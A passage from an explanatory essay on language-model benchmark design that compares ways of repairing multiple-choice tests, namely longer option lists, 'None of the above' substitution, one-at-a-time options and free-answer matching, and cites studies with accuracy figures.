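Adding options lowers the chance rate. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) tested lists of 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 Korean sentences, where the task is to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error. They used 30 faulty sentences and drew the correct ones from a pool of 750. For each faulty sentence and list length, they ran 1,000 trials with new distractors in a new order. A sentence could be a distractor only if three spell checkers all accepted it, and a target only if all three rejected it.

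Five models did the task with distractors of every difficulty level. These are their accuracies in percent, with the share of answers that fell in the first 20 positions of the long list:

| Model | 4 options | 100 options | Answers in the first 20 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 85.7 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 71.7 | 16 |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0 | 56.6 | 8 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6 | 21.2 | 71 |
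| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 81.2 | 14.0 | 64 |

HyperCLOVAX-Think beat A.X-4.0 with four options but scored less than half as much with a hundred. Long lists can therefore separate models that score similarly on short ones. They also expose position bias. The two weakest models chose one of the first 20 options more than 60% of the time, when an even spread would be 20%. Shuffling gives every model the same mix of correct-answer positions, but a model may still ignore options near the end of the list.

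Adding options also lengthens the prompt, so Lee and Son added irrelevant text to test whether length alone caused the drop. They conclude that the main difficulty is telling similar candidates apart, but the evidence is clearer for some models than for others. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell 25.6 points from 4 to 100 options, and with 100 options it differed by 13.7 points between the best and worst kinds of added text. HyperCLOVAX-Think's accuracy varied by up to 47 points in an easier version of the task.

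The task is also of little use for detecting shortcuts that bypass the stem. The question is the same for every item, so an options-only test withholds no information from the model.

Adding more options doesn't remove the overlap cue, because the key still has the fewest total differences from the other options unless every edit falls on the same element. A test-taker who used this cue could score just as high with 100 options as with four, and the score would look more impressive because the chance rate would be only 1%.

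True distractors also become a serious risk. In the earlier invented example, a random candidate absent from the graph had a 0.3% chance of being true, and a close neighbour had a 7% chance. With 99 distractors, about a quarter of items would contain a true one if the distractors were chosen at random, and practically all would if they were close neighbours. Spelling avoids this because three programs can check each sentence. Most facts about diseases or materials have no equivalent check, and few have 99 plausible near-misses.

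### "None of the above"

A model that picks the most plausible option will fail when no option is correct. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) uses this as an automatic repair. It replaces a randomly chosen option with "None of the above", which becomes the key if the original key was removed. Across 18 open models, accuracy fell by an average of about 12 points, and Qwen2.5-7B lost almost 20.

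The drop in accuracy probably comes mostly from items whose correct answer was removed. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU items with "None of the above" as either a distractor or the correct answer. It hardly affected accuracy as a distractor but cut it by 30% to 50% as the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%.

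Researchers often read such a drop as a sign of memorisation. *None of the Others* (2025) replaced the key with "None of the other answers" in MMLU and in a set of Spanish university entrance questions, and some models scored below chance. Neither random guessing nor ordinary ignorance would produce that result, so the models must have been avoiding the new option. *None of the Others* suggests they had learned in training that such an option is seldom correct, a fact about exams that has no bearing on whether a model knows the subject.

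Training can change this preference. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions where "None of the above" was sometimes the correct answer and sometimes a distractor, and compared it with a version trained on ordinary questions. In the best case, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the option was correct but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a distractor, so some of the gain came from choosing the option more often.

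Newer models still make the error. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct answer from 1,118 mathematics items in MMLU-Pro. They told models that a wrong choice would lose a point and that they should abstain if no option was valid. On the items that each model had solved in all three of its ordinary runs, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 10.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano 45.5%. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose wrongly on 9.1% of its solved items with the full instruction and on 31.2% when the prompt mentioned only the penalty. The results therefore depend on whether the prompt warns that the answer may be missing, as well as on the model's ability to detect that it is.

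The repair works only if the remaining options are all wrong. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct answer in 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers" and asked a clinician to check each one. Only 68 passed. On those, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 80.9% to 42.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. Elhady and colleagues met the same problem in questions that ask for the best answer, because the second-best option becomes correct once the best one is gone. They trained a classifier to recognise such questions, about 20% of MMLU items, and left them unchanged.

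The share could be far higher in a benchmark of near-misses. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question whose correct answer is "a fetus" and whose distractors include "an embryo", the preceding stage of development. Once "a fetus" is removed, "an embryo" looks like the intended answer. They excluded questions whose options form a progression, but a benchmark builder who uses neighbouring concepts as distractors produces such options on purpose.

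The grain-boundary item fails more plainly, because once its key is removed, the option that requires "at least one" crystal is true and "None of the above" is false. More than half the distractors in Vaidya and colleagues' disease benchmark are true in this way. If they were spread randomly across the items, only about one item in nine would have no true distractor, and some of the rest would contain statements that the ontology leaves open.

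Replacing an option with "None of the above" also leaves the overlap cue in place. Suppose the key is (a, b, c), the distractors are (x, b, c), (a, y, c) and (a, b, z), and "None of the above" replaces the key. Among the distractors, a is still the most common first element, b the most common second and c the most common third. A test-taker can combine these, see that (a, b, c) is not listed, and choose "None of the above" without reading the stem. If "None of the above" replaces a distractor instead, the same method leads to the key.

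### One option at a time

Overlap is visible only to someone who can compare the options. Researchers who study human exams have tried to prevent the comparison by showing the options in sequence. The test-taker sees one option and must accept or reject it before the next appears, and the item ends as soon as the answer is settled. A guesser gains nothing from this. Someone who accepts each option with probability q has the following chance of success on a four-option item:

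(1 − (1 − q)⁴) / 4

This never exceeds 25%, and it reaches that figure only for someone who always accepts the first option.

Willing (2013), in *Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice*, tested the format on 181 psychology students with 24 hard questions. Some students got versions with planted cues, such as a key that was longer than the distractors. The cues raised scores in both formats, but by considerably less when the options came one at a time. She found the same with a published test for doctors in which cues gave away eight of the ten answers. Cues still helped when options came one at a time, most likely because people can remember and compare the options they have seen.

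Presenting the options in sequence introduces a new source of error. In an experiment with 4,490 people and questions about politics, Willing found that items were harder the later the key appeared. They were also harder when the most tempting distractor came before the key, because a test-taker who accepts that distractor never sees the key. This effect was medium-sized in the sequential format and small in the ordinary one. It would be severe in a test made of near-misses, since every distractor is tempting.

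Willing's sequential test of political knowledge weakened the cues but was no more reliable or valid than the ordinary version. *An Experimental Validation of Sequential Multiple-Choice Tests* (Papenberg, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2021) reports a similar result. The researchers taught people different amounts about an unfamiliar subject, so they knew in advance who should score higher. Showing options one at a time greatly reduced successful guessing, but the two formats were about equally valid measures of what people knew.

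A tester can give a language model each option in a separate prompt, so that, unlike a person, it has no memory of the others. Chandak and colleagues call this multiple-choice verification. The model gets credit for an item only if it judges the key true and every distractor false. This removes overlap, the odd-one-out cue and position habits, but leaves any cue within a single option, such as an absurd or clumsily worded claim.

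The rule also gets stricter as the number of options grows. A model that judges each statement correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets full credit on 81% of four-option items and 60% of ten-option items. This makes benchmarks with different numbers of options harder to compare, though a tester could report accuracy per statement instead.

Separate verification is attractive for near-misses because it tests whether a model can judge the truth of each one. It requires distractors that are false on their own, so Vaidya and colleagues' contradictions would still work in this format, but their weakenings would not.

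### Removing the options

The last repair does away with the list. In answer matching, the tested model answers the question freely, and a second model compares its response with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues measured how well this agrees with the truth by using Scott's π, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

π = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and E is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they mark answers correct. If both mark half of all answers correct, E is 0.5, so a π of 0.97 means they agree on 98.5% of answers and a π of 0.26 means they agree on 63%.

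They used the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check exactly. Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions freely and in a multiple-choice version, and each grading method had to agree with the program about which questions the model could answer:

| Method | π |
|---|---|
| Matching to a reference, DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Matching to a reference, Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
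| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Each option verified separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option scored as a continuation of the question | 0.07 |

A small matcher did as well as a large one because comparing two answers is much easier than solving the problem. In 85% of the multiple-choice errors, the model got credit for a question that it could not answer in free-form. Separate verification put the model's overall accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, yet the two methods often disagreed about individual questions. A format can therefore estimate overall accuracy correctly while misidentifying which questions a model can answer.

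The ground truth here is whether the model can produce the answer, whereas a multiple-choice item tests whether it can recognise one. The low π of 0.26 for multiple choice shows that these abilities differ, at least for this model and these problems, but not that multiple choice measures recognition badly.

For questions answered in words, the researchers compared automatic grades with 800 human grades on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Recent matchers agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Without options, model rankings changed and scores on GPQA Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, with the best model tested in 2025 reaching 60%. The method cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they have options. They tend to solve the problem first and start again if their answer isn't listed, which is also how the options correct their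 mistakes.

Removing the options removes every cue in them, but it also makes many questions unanswerable. Human graders kept only questions that had one correct answer and could be answered without seeing the choices, which excluded more than half. The remaining questions leaned towards science and engineering. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague answer or several answers at once.

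The matcher would often reject correct answers to questions about relations, since many relations have several correct objects. Asked which disease betaxolol can treat, a model might answer "glaucoma". That is correct, but the matcher would reject it because the reference answer is arterial hypertension. A builder could accept a list of answers, but a graph with missing facts can't supply the complete list this would require.

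A free response can also omit the element that a near-miss distractor changes. If a model's description of a grain boundary leaves out the number of crystals, the matcher can't check whether the model would get it right. The builder can instead ask for that element directly, with a question such as "How many crystals meet at a grain boundary?", which has a short answer and needs no distractors. This works for near-misses that change a number and for many that change a concept.

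Asking a model what lies on either side of a grain boundary doesn't test the alloy-crystal distractor, because the model will say "crystals" or "grains" whether or not it would have accepted the distractor's narrower description. To find out, a tester has to present the false claim and ask whether it is true of every grain boundary. A blind guess is right half the time on such a question, so the tester needs many of them, with equal numbers of true and false claims in similar wording.
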